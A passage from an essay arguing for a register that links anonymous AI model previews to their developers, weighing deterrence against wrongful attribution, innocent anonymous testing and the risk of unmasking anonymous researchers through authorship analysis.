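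Deterrence also depends on identification, because a developer who expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear punishment. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) discusses the related problem of crimes committed through AI agents by users nobody can identify. It suggests that the developer or the company deploying the agent would have to bear responsibility instead, but finds it unclear how. If the developer is also unknown, only the deploying company can be held responsible. A register could provide some deterrence by preserving evidence, because a developer might worry that one careless release would link them to all their earlier ones.

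### Objections to tracking

Union Alpha shows how a register could lead to a wrongful accusation. AI前线 reported that Union Alpha had the same maximum answer length as Ox Alpha, and that users got similar results when they compared it with GLM-5.3-Flash, the finished version of Ox Alpha. A careless register keeper might have put Union Alpha and Ox Alpha in one cluster. Because Zhipu had already claimed Ox Alpha, this would have linked Union Alpha's real developer, Unbiased, to Zhipu, which is on the Entity List.

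Labelling a cluster with a neutral number only postpones this danger, because once somebody identifies one release in the cluster, readers will attribute the rest to the same developer. The register's keepers can reduce the risk by publishing measurements instead of guesses about companies, publishing only hashes of any predictions, and letting developers dispute links confidentially. They should also review the whole cluster before adding a company's name to any part of it.

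Developers with nothing to hide may object that a register modelled on the tracking of hackers makes an ordinary preview look sinister. Willison notes that anonymous testing is popular with users, and it lets them judge a model without knowing the brand. A developer's long silence may also be innocent. GitKraken suggests that a company may drop a model that performs poorly or costs too much to run.

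The keepers could record new previews privately and wait 60 days before publishing a developer cluster. Every claimed release of 2026 whose timing is known had a named developer within 44 days, so most ordinary previews would never appear in a public cluster. Warnings about fake websites or harmful behaviour shouldn't have to wait.

The objection that a register could endanger anonymous researchers is harder to answer. Some people who upload models may need to hide their identity, for example to publish a model that their government or employer wants to suppress. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a study of how well AI can identify the author of a text, warns that this ability is especially dangerous for whistleblowers, activists and survivors of abuse. A register that collected writing samples and upload times could help someone find such a person, even if its keepers never published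 a name.

The keepers should therefore collect evidence about models and services, but not the uploader's writing style or other personal traces. Some open-weight releases will then be impossible to link, because the uploader's habits may be all they have in common. That is acceptable for harmless models, and if a model has caused serious harm, investigators with legal authority can ask the hosting site for its account records.
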